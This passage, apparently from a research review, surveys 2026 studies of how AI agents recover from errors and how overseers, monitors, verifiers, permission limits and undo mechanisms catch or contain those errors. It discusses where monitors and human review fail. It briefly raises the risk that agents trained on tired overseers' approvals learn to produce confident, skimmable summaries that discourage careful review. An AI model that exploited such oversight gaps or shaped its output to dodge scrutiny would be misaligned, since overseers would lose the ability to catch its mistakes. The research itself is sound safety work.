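Reasoning before acting largely removes the blind spot, but it doesn't make an agent good at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) studied the small model Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The model made errors in 19.5% of its steps and later corrected only 18.7% of those errors, according to a language model that judged the runs.

Li and Cai's method trains a model on examples of recovery that it produces itself:

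1. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software looks for points where attempts with the same beginning diverge and end with different results. It also looks for loops.
2. A stronger model compares the attempts, or examines the loop, and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The software restores a saved state from the poor attempt, adds the hint and lets the model continue.
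4. Training rewards the new actions according to how much better the new attempt turned out than the original.
5. The software removes the hint before updating the model, so the model learns to change course without one.

This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on two sets of tool-use tasks from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, raised it to 41.3. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely added another 1.9 points, and the recovery examples added the last 2.1. Ordinary training made errors rarer but hardly changed the share that the model corrected. The full method raised that share by 2.5 percentage points more than ordinary training did, but most errors still went uncorrected.

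Hu and colleagues tested more directly whether training on recoveries helps more than training on successes. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries and another on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The original model detected 19.9% of the errors it inherited, the copy trained on successes 23.6%, and the copy trained on recoveries 35.2%. Recovery training also helped when the agent started with no error, raising completion on a set of desktop tasks from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on successes raised it to 13.8%.

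Full recovery remained rare. When the trained model started right after the error, it completed 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2% before training. Neither version completed any task when it started 20 or more steps after the error. In both studies, training helped agents notice or fix individual errors, but recovery was still far from dependable.

### Fresh sessions and separate evaluators

If models overlook errors because the errors are their own, the same model should catch more of them when it reviews the work in a new session, where nothing identifies the work as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each containing five planted errors.

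| Type of review | Planted errors found | Comments that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh session, work and original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than reviewing twice in the same session, but not clearly better than reviewing once. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but two of those advantages were no longer statistically significant after Song excluded a batch of results that could not be verified. A fresh session may remove the blind spot, but every type of review still missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

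Developers can also train a separate evaluator. Rahman and colleagues used their human labels to train Scout, a small model, to find the first mistake in a run. An agent attempted each task several times, and Scout selected the most promising attempt. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis.

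Scout selects among finished runs instead of correcting them. This works only if the agent can try the task several times without doing harm, which is easy with code in a sealed-off computer but not with payments or messages to customers. Kamoi and colleagues noted that studies of self-correction often leave out strong alternatives, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, so it was unclear whether correction was the better use of the same computing power.

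An evaluator's criticism also helps only if the agent acts on it properly, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly failed to do so.

### What a reliable checker permits

An agent with an external checker that is almost never wrong no longer has to recognise its own mistakes, because it can keep trying until something passes. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting a task right on each independent attempt. With a perfect checker, it has a 99% chance of success within 44 attempts, but without one it would have no way to tell which of the 44 to submit.

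Mathematical proof comes closest to this ideal. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. They proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and that the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verify it.

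Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The agents presumably made many mistakes in 88 hours, but nobody had to search the 2.7 million messages for them, because a proof that still depended on one would not have passed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still had to check that the statement proved in Lean was the one mathematicians had asked about. That check is a much smaller job than following the run.

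The run is weaker evidence that agents can correct themselves unaided. The Lean check came after the agents had found their proof, and OpenAI doesn't say how they caught mistakes before then. Its staff also guided the work by moving agents from other problems, switching to a newer version of the model partway through, and using the coding agent Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

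Most work has no checker as reliable as Lean, and even a small rate of false approvals matters when an agent can try repeatedly. Suppose a checker approves every correct attempt but also 5% of wrong ones. If the agent is right on one attempt in ten, 31% of the results that pass will be wrong. If the task is harder and the agent is right only once in a hundred attempts, 83% will be wrong. Software tests that are good enough for routine work may therefore be unreliable on the tasks an agent finds hardest.

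## Three views of how oversight should respond

Agents fix many of their small errors but few of their serious ones, and most work has no checker as reliable as Lean. An overseer therefore still has to decide when to step in and what else to rely on. Researchers have proposed three broad approaches. With selective intervention, the overseer lets the agent continue unless it seems unlikely to recover. People-centred oversight changes the agent's interface and the overseer's job so that people can still judge the work. Built-in safeguards, such as permission limits, independent checks and ways to undo actions, make the outcome depend less on someone catching a mistake in time.

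### Selective intervention

The argument for waiting comes mainly from *When to Intervene?*, in which agents recovered from about half of their errors, typically within two or three steps. Help may take effect after the agent has already fixed the problem, or it may interrupt a repair in progress. *When to Intervene?* also suggests that working through an error may prepare an agent for later ones of the same type, and concludes that help should go first to errors the agent is unlikely to fix.

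In one view, oversight is a repeated choice. A detector checks the run so far and flags an error. The overseer, which may be a program, then either waits or gives the agent guidance. If it waits, it can decide again a few steps later, with more of the run to judge from. Waiting gives the agent a chance to recover, but it takes time and further steps.

To inform this choice, the researchers built ReCoF, a program that predicts whether an agent will fix an error as soon as it occurs. ReCoF receives the task's goal and up to five of the latest steps, including any screenshots. Small models trained on past errors check for patterns that preceded recovery, and a language model separately estimates how hard the error will be for this agent to fix. ReCoF then combines these predictions, adjusting for differences between the models that agents use. The researchers tested the predictions but did not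 carry out any interventions, so it is unknown whether agents would complete more tasks if interventions were based on ReCoF's predictions.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested interventions and found that the same help can rescue one run and harm another. An agent using the small model Qwen3-14B performed household tasks in a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through, the harness replaced what the agent should have seen with an observation from two actions earlier. The researchers then continued the run from that point with and without a "refresh", an extra action that shows the agent its current surroundings. They counted a rescue when only the run with the refresh succeeded, and a harm when only the run without it did.

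Across 106 tasks, refreshing after an outdated observation rescued 17 runs and harmed 10. When the agent's information was already correct, refreshing rescued 2 runs and harmed 6. The net effects are small enough to be due to chance, but an average alone doesn't show how many runs changed in each direction.

Xiao and colleagues used such pairs to train a program that decides when to refresh. It estimates *p*₀, the chance of success if the agent continues alone, and *p*₁, the chance after a refresh, and combines them in a score:

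score = (1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − *λp*₀(1 − *p*₁)

The first part is large when the agent will probably fail alone but succeed with help. The second is large when help would probably spoil a run that is going well. The weight on that harm is *λ*, which Xiao and colleagues set to 2. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success alone and an 80% chance after a refresh. The score is 0.24 − 2 × 0.14 = −0.04, so the program leaves the agent alone, even though a refresh would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points.

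On 75 new tasks, each under four conditions, the program raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It never interrupted an agent whose information was correct. A simpler program that looked only for signs of a faulty observation refreshed about as often and gained two percentage points instead of three, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also unclear why refreshing works. In a separate test, refreshing rescued ten runs, and eight of those also succeeded when the harness performed the refresh but hid the new observation from the agent.

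*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes predicting failure from predicting whether help would prevent it. Two agents may be equally likely to fail, even though one needs only a single missing fact and the other lacks an ability the task requires. In the same household simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained one monitor to predict failure and another to predict the benefit of intervening. Average regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, was 0.51 for the first monitor and 0.09 for the second. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

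Language models that supervise other models tend to intervene early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acted as teachers who could interrupt another model as it worked on a problem. They interrupted often and sooner than human teachers did, even when the student would have reached the right answer alone. When the models had full information, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the students who would have succeeded. They apparently hold back when they know the student will succeed, but an overseer of a real run doesn't have that information.

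*AgentTether* (2026) describes a harness that checks an agent's run whenever a tool returns a result or the agent produces text. The harness intervenes only on explicit evidence, such as a loop, an unexpected destructive action or a confirmed drift from the user's intent, and then chooses the least disruptive response.

Selective intervention assumes that agents will fix a large share of their errors and that waiting does little damage. This is plausible for slips such as typing in the wrong box. It is less plausible for serious mistakes. It is also less plausible for hidden ones, because an overseer can't choose between waiting and helping until something detects the error. It also isn't established that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from the next.

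### People-centred oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents wear down the attention and skills people need to oversee them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that someone has to judge an agent's work during the run. Developers build agents to choose their own steps, so no test can cover every sequence of actions in advance, and a review of the result can miss what happened on the way. The person judging the work is usually the user, who also has a job to finish. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and it asks for approval so often that the user starts approving requests out of habit. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so gets less practice at the skills needed to judge it.

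Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. By this reasoning, better self-correction could make oversight harder. If an agent fixes its routine errors, a person has to handle the rarer, less familiar ones with less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they present as a risk, not something they have observed. A tired overseer approves plans quickly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of good work when they train the agent's next version, it may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

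They recommend many measures, which developers and employers would use in combination:

| Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. At risky moments, they have to name the assumption behind their approval. |
| Decision design | The agent works alone within set limits and presents related changes together for review. Software checks whatever needs no human judgement. |
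| Behavioural monitoring | Software tracks how long reviews take and how often overseers disagree with the agent. Planted errors show whether they still notice mistakes. |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI. They learn which errors to expect and how to recognise their own fatigue. |
| Workload | Overseers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long runs in shifts. |
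| Role design | Overseers have the expertise to judge the work, don't benefit from approving it and have no output targets that discourage careful review. |

Several of these measures are meant to show whether review has become a formality. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if complicated work takes no longer to review than simple work, the overseer may have stopped reading closely. A missed planted error is more direct evidence, and could trigger a break or retraining. Breaks, rotations, planted errors and later audits don't rely on overseers to notice their own decline.

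Behavioural monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to rate staff. A measure can become unreliable once people know about it. For example, if staff have to spend a minimum time on each review, they can leave the window open without reading. There is also some evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

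Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or an unqualified reviewer.

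They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has demonstrated such systems, and different users want conflicting things, so some failures will remain. Training on human approval doesn't solve this, because it assumes people approve carefully.

These replies explain why overseers may need more support, but they don't show that the proposed measures provide enough. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of the measures from research on earlier automation and on how people use computers. They haven't tested the measures together, and they call for others to evaluate them with agents.

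Other work supports the idea that oversight involves more than approving actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) identified three practices in scientific settings: auditing after a run, monitoring during it, and steering. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers start overseeing an agent before the run. They revise the agent's plan with it, suggest solutions, and configure it to avoid mistakes they expect. Someone who helped write the plan should more easily notice when the agent departs from it.

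People-centred oversight assumes that agents will keep making some mistakes that only a person with the right knowledge can judge, and that people can still judge them if their tools and working conditions are good enough. It doesn't depend on any particular rate of self-correction.

### Built-in safeguards

Even an attentive overseer may not save a run, because detecting a problem doesn't fix it. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Built-in safeguards limit the damage a mistake can do, whether or not the agent recognises it.

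The process starts with a task contract. Before the run begins, it fixes the goal, the authorised actions, what is out of scope, and what evidence will count as completion. The agent can change its plan, but it can't redefine success when the work becomes difficult.

Permission limits enforce the contract. Software outside the model checks each proposed action and blocks those the rules forbid, regardless of the agent's reasons. Progent, a system Wang and colleagues describe, can tighten an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them. In the Alex Turner run, a ban on changing the user directory would not have stopped the agent from messaging the wrong colleague, because sending messages was permitted.

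Irreversible actions need stricter controls, such as human approval. But a person who approves actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* gives the example of a record that shows 47 approvals but not what the approved actions lead to. One way to deal with this is staging, as in a system called Cordon, which holds the agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any.

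An independent judge is a separate model or program that decides whether a result is acceptable. Its usefulness depends on how often it catches the errors that the agent's own checks missed:

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(judge misses, given that the agent missed)

If the agent misses 20% of its errors and the judge misses 20% of those, 4% of errors get past both. If both rely on the same outdated document, the judge might miss 80% of the errors the agent missed, and 16% would get past both. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use. A second model that reads the same summary may add little.

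The harness can also re-check the agent's beliefs against the environment before the agent acts on them. For example, it can look up who received a message before letting the agent wait for a reply.

Wang and colleagues estimated how many of the 95 failed runs each safeguard could have reached, meaning that it could have observed the error and acted on the part of the system the error affected. Several safeguards can count for the same run:

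| Safeguard | Failed runs within reach | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 74% | It catches errors that the agent missed |
| Task contract | 67% | The original description of the task is right |
| Re-checking beliefs | 43% | The relevant facts are visible and cheap to look up |
| Rule for stalled runs | 40% | The rule can tell slow progress from none |
| Recorded sources | 38% | Corrections reach everything that relied on the source |
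| Human review | 33% | The reviewer has enough time, evidence and authority |
| Permission limits | 32% | The rules cover the harmful action and the agent can't bypass them |

Recorded sources were the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard, while human review was the most direct in none. Most of those 20 runs involved invented facts, which the harness could have rejected by requiring a source for every claim added to the agent's notes.

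These percentages are Claude's judgements, based on written records, about which safeguards could have reached each error. Nobody reran the agents with those safeguards in place. A judge counted as reaching an error if it could have read the evidence, but a real judge might have ignored that evidence, as the agents did. All the runs had failed, so the percentages also don't show how often each safeguard would have blocked good work.

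A contract can also preserve a mistake. In 13 of the runs, the fault was present from the start, usually because a managing agent had garbled the task or substituted another when passing it to its team. A contract based on that version would have held the team to the wrong goal.

### The limits of undo

The simplest way to undo a mistake is to restore the agent to an earlier saved state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring it to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would still have had the same fault. In the other four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared, which restoring one agent doesn't change.

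Even the estimate of 35 assumes that someone has found the fault and knows how far back to go. A saved state detects nothing by itself, and Wang and colleagues counted only one run in which it could have both observed and reached the error. A restore is therefore useful only if it comes with new information, such as a corrected plan or a note about what went wrong.

Restoring the agent also doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. The agent may lose its record of a payment and make it again. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a unique key, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. But an agent may word the second request slightly differently, and a key derived from the original wording would no longer match. The harness can attach the key itself. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, putting a key on every request to change data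 cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Another option is compensation, which means taking an action that offsets the earlier one, such as cancelling an order. The Planarian system records a compensating action for each change an agent makes to a remote service, and carries out these actions when it rolls the agent back. Compensation works only if such an action exists and succeeds. Wang and colleagues' runs provide almost no evidence on how well it works, because in 92 runs the agents never changed a shared or outside system.

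Companies also use durable execution, which lets an agent resume its work after a crash. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. Software records the result of each step that involves the outside world. If the agent's program crashes, it restarts, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. This prevents a crash from ruining weeks of work, but it does not correct a bad decision. If the agent had ordered the wrong part, the restarted program would still wait for that part to arrive.

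### How the approaches fit together

The three approaches could be combined to oversee Prakash's agent. An overseer could leave the agent to correct a badly worded request for a quote, since the delay would do little harm. A spending limit would cap the loss from a bad order. The manager would write down what seems a reasonable price before seeing the agent's recommendation, and would occasionally receive a planted error. When the goods arrived, an independent check would compare them with the original shortage rather than with the agent's notes.

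The published proposals already overlap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what agents can do alone, explicit checks before consequential actions, and automatic checks where no judgement is needed, all of which are also built-in safeguards. Wang and colleagues want human reviewers to see the proposed effects of an action, the checks already made, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required. This would address some of Mitchell and colleagues' complaints about current interfaces. Limits also make selective intervention safer, because an overseer can wait for an agent to correct itself only if the agent can't do lasting damage in the meantime.

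But the approaches also conflict. Selective intervention saves attention by involving people less often, which Mitchell and colleagues expect to weaken people's skills. Planted errors and practice without AI might offset this, but they take some of the time that selective intervention saves. Permission limits can hinder self-correction. For example, an agent that may place orders but not cancel them can't fix a wrong order without help.

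Which approach to rely on most depends on three disputed points. Selective intervention needs monitors that can pick out the errors that matter, including ones the agent hasn't noticed. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on when to intervene, so people may not be able to supply a reliable standard for such monitors.

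People also disagree about whether reviewers will keep checking an agent that usually recovers. If suitable tools and working conditions keep reviewers checking, they can handle the unfamiliar cases that monitors and rules miss. Otherwise, requiring their approval adds delay without adding much protection.

The remaining dispute is over harm that correction cannot repair. It makes sense to let an agent work and fix problems afterwards when it can reverse almost everything it does, but an action that can cause permanent harm needs a limit or approval beforehand, however good the agent is at correcting itself.

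## Can a monitor tell which mistakes need intervention?

Selective intervention depends on a monitor that can tell which mistakes matter. The monitor may have to recognise that a run has failed, find the step where it went wrong, or predict during the run whether the agent will fix an error by itself. These are separate tasks. In the Alex Turner run, counting identical replies would have shown that the agent was stuck, but not that it had written to the wrong person. Predicting whether the agent would recover would have been harder still, because no reply was overdue when it sent that message.

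### Judging finished runs

Researchers usually test AI judges on finished runs. This makes the work easier than live monitoring, because the record also shows what happened after each mistake. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their human-labelled runs into a benchmark of this kind. Six leading models each read whole runs and had to name the first mistake or answer that there was none. The table shows how often they found the mistake in failed runs:

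| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within three steps | Computer use, exact step | Computer use, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

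A guess within three steps of the mistake is close enough to show a person where to look, but it may not be close enough for a program that restores the agent to a saved state, because a state saved after the mistake still contains it.

The judges did better on biological data analysis, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of failed runs. But there were only 38 of those runs, and they were much shorter, averaging about 12 steps. Within each kind of task, the judges' guesses were furthest off on the longest runs. Some of this is unavoidable, since a guess can miss by more steps in a longer run.

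Deciding whether a run had gone wrong at all was easier, but the judges were unreliable in opposite ways. In software, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, though 39% of its flags were on correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed runs.

In both computer use and software, the best models were only slightly better than a judge that flagged every run. The benchmark used F1 scores, which combine the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best score was 88% in computer use and 70% in software, while flagging every run would have scored 86% and 68%. The computer-use scores were higher largely because three-quarters of those runs had failed. GPT-5.5's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 80% of the correct computer-use runs. Stronger models released since then may do better.

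*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also found that mistakes are harder to locate in longer runs. Human experts labelled all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 models then tried to reproduce the labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, matched 81.6% of the labels but correctly identified the first harmful step in only 65.8% of runs. The 65.8% also counts runs where the model correctly found no harmful step, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table, which cover only failed runs.

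In the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy in judging individual steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy in identifying the first harmful step fell by 11 to 22. The labelling rules may explain part of the difference. Once an agent had made a mistake, the annotators also marked the later steps that depended on it as harmful. A judge can therefore recognise that the later steps are wrong without knowing which mistake came first. Even the longest type of task in this benchmark averaged about 14 agent steps, so the results are weak evidence about runs of several hundred.

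Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two models most closely, and both tended to label too many steps as helpful. They had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing. Whether exploration was worthwhile is often clear only later in the run, and a live monitor has only the steps so far.

### Training a small verifier

Scout, the verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on their human labels, has four billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen 3.5-397B.

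In the first stage of training, Gemini 3 Flash received runs with their human labels and explained in writing why each step was right or wrong. The researchers kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels, and Scout learned to reproduce them. In the second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write analyses like those that best matched the labels.

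A good reward for this stage was hard to define because about 91% of the steps in the training runs were correct. If Scout had to label every step of a long run correctly, it would almost never earn a reward. Another option is to average two recall rates: *R*꜀, the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and *R*ᵢ, the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. But a model that calls every step correct would score (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 without finding any mistakes.

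Multiplying the two rates solves this problem. Calling every step correct now scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does calling every step incorrect. A model that recognises 90% of the correct steps and 60% of the incorrect ones scores 0.54. For a run that contains a mistake, the full reward is:

reward = 0.7 × *R*꜀ × *R*ᵢ + 0.3 × *V*

*V* is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. This term matters early in training, when all four analyses may miss a real mistake. The product is then 0 for all of them, and Scout can learn only if their overall verdicts differ. For a run with no mistakes, a simpler score replaces the product, which is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

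Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges on 258 runs that were not in its training data. It also chose better among an agent's finished attempts. On terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. There were only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead is about five tasks.

In software repair, Scout's advantage was small. Its choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, against 77.4% for choices by Gemini 3 Flash, and one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8% in a single attempt. Scout chose by estimating the probability that a whole run was correct, so the gains show that it can compare finished attempts, which doesn't require finding the step where each one went wrong.

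None of this tests live intervention, since every attempt had ended before Scout read it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could flag a serious mistake as it happens and let the agent back out. The verifier would have to judge each step without seeing its consequences, and the agent would have to use the warning well.

### Predicting whether an error will last

ReCoF, the predictor from *When to Intervene?*, comes closer to what an overseer needs during a run because it uses only the task's goal and the last few steps up to the error. But the researchers specify which step contains the error, so a working system would also need a way to detect errors.

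They tested ReCoF on 238 errors from tasks that it had not seen in training:

| Model used by the agent | Macro-F1 | Lasting errors flagged | Flagged errors that lasted | Lasting errors flagged by a language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 74.7% | 69.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 64.4% | 72.2% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 44.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for errors that lasted and one for errors the agent fixed. A predictor therefore can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

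ReCoF missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors that needed intervention, and about three in ten of its alarms were for errors the agent later fixed. It still flagged more of the lasting errors than a language model did when asked for a prediction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, its Macro-F1 was only 1.3 points higher than the language model's. The samples were also small. The published rates imply that the 58.9% figure for Kimi K2.5 is based on only 18 lasting errors. The researchers didn't intervene in any of the runs, so the results don't show whether acting on the predictions would help.

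### Why alarms become less reliable as agents improve

Suppose an agent makes ten errors in each run. A monitor flags 80% of the errors that will last and 20% of those that the agent will fix. The value of an alarm then depends heavily on how good the agent is at correcting itself:

| In ten runs, with 100 errors | Half of errors last | 5% of errors last |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting errors | 50 | 5 |
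| Lasting errors flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Other errors flagged | 10 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are warranted | 80% | 17% |
| Lasting errors missed | 10 | 1 |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. When only 5% of errors last, it raises fewer alarms and misses fewer lasting errors, so the overseer is better off overall. But more than four in five alarms are now for errors the agent would have fixed. To bring the share of warranted alarms back to 80%, the monitor would have to flag only about 1% of the errors the agent will fix, instead of 20%.

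These rates are close to what ReCoF achieved. Its results across all 238 errors imply that it flagged roughly 69% of lasting errors and 21% of the others. The 5% is hypothetical, however. In *When to Intervene?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third of its errors unfixed. At that rate, two-thirds of the example's alarms would be warranted.

The example also assumes that lasting errors stay equally easy to spot, but agents probably learn to fix the obvious ones first. The errors that remain may be like those Dokme and colleagues studied, where the software accepted a wrong action and reported success. If the monitor flagged only 40% of such errors, it would catch two of the five in the right-hand column, and only about one alarm in ten would be warranted.

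A real monitor also has to watch steps that contain no error. If each run has 100 steps and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the 90 correct ones, it raises another 45 false alarms over ten runs. The share of alarms that are warranted then falls to 42% if half of the errors last, and to 6% if only 5% of them do.

Waiting would help, because agents that recover often do so within two or three steps. If three-quarters of the temporary errors disappeared during a short delay before the monitor judged them, the right-hand column would show about five unnecessary alarms instead of 19, and nearly half of all alarms would be warranted. This works only if the lasting errors do no serious damage during the delay.

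Whether an overseer should respond to alarms depends on how much harm errors and interruptions do, as well as on the share of alarms that are warranted. With four warranted alarms and 19 unnecessary ones, responding to all of them is worthwhile if each warranted response prevents more than 4.75 times the harm that an unnecessary one causes. That is easily true if the lasting errors delete customers' data and each interruption takes a minute, but it may not be if the errors are cosmetic or an interruption can ruin a run that was going well.

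### When monitors step in

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that letting a monitor interrupt an agent based on its predictions can do a lot of harm. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict from an agent's latest steps whether the run would fail. Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failed run about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that failure was likely.

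They compared each agent's success with and without the critic on questions that require several facts, on harder research questions, and on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The table gives the success rate without the critic, followed by the best result among four versions of the intervention:

| Model used by the agent | Multi-fact questions | Research questions | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
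| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervention never improved results on either set of questions, and it made one agent's results much worse. It helped slightly on the household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed without it.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it spoils. Then:

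change in success = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 household tasks, *p* was 89%, *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half of its tasks, the same *r* and *d* would have produced a loss of 22 points. The estimate of *d* is very rough because so few runs in the pilot succeeded.

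As agents become more reliable, intervention can rescue fewer failures and spoil more successes. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks and intervention rescues half of those failures. Intervention then does more harm than good if it spoils more than one in eight of the tasks that would have succeeded.

Better prediction would not have solved the problem. On the multi-fact questions, Qwen3-8B succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% with one version of the critic, and 49% when the harness intervened equally often but at random. Even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the agent. Perfectly choosing the better of two finished attempts would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

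The interventions were crude, however, because the warning didn't specify what was wrong. Runs were also limited to 15 actions. On the multi-fact questions, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give the right answer. In a much longer run, a monitor could avoid much of this harm by not intervening at the start.

More specific help has worked better. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that reads the agent's current action and the five steps before it. If an action has an invalid format, the monitor prompts the agent for a valid one. If the agent is looping or making claims that don't match what it has observed, the monitor describes the problem and adds up to five lessons from similar failures that agents recovered from.

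To measure the effect of this guidance, the researchers took 200 points where Sentry had stepped in and continued each run twice, once with the guidance and once without. Agents recovered from the immediate problem 60.5% of the time with guidance and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Sentry's own verifier judged the recoveries, and human annotators agreed with 81.8% of its judgements.

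Sentry's benefit depended on its check for whether the agent needed help. In a simulated online shop, the agent's average score was 0.170 alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When the researchers removed the check, the score fell to 0.136, worse than with no help. They also tested four earlier monitors on the same four sets of tasks. In five of the 16 comparisons, the agent scored lower with the monitor than without it, although some of the differences were tiny.

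These results are compatible with those of Vasudev and colleagues. Ji and colleagues mainly used the small model Qwen3.5-9B, which solved only 20% of the software tasks by itself, so there were many failures to rescue. Having Sentry correct invalid actions also carries little risk, because a program can check an action's format with certainty. It is less clear how much Sentry would help a strong agent whose remaining errors are subtle.

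A pointless request to reconsider can be particularly harmful. In household experiments by Xiao and colleagues, asking an agent to replan when its information was already correct lowered its success rate by 15 percentage points. Showing the agent its surroundings again lowered the rate by nine points. When the information was out of date, refreshing it late raised the success rate by 13 points, while replanning without fresh information raised it by only 1.5.

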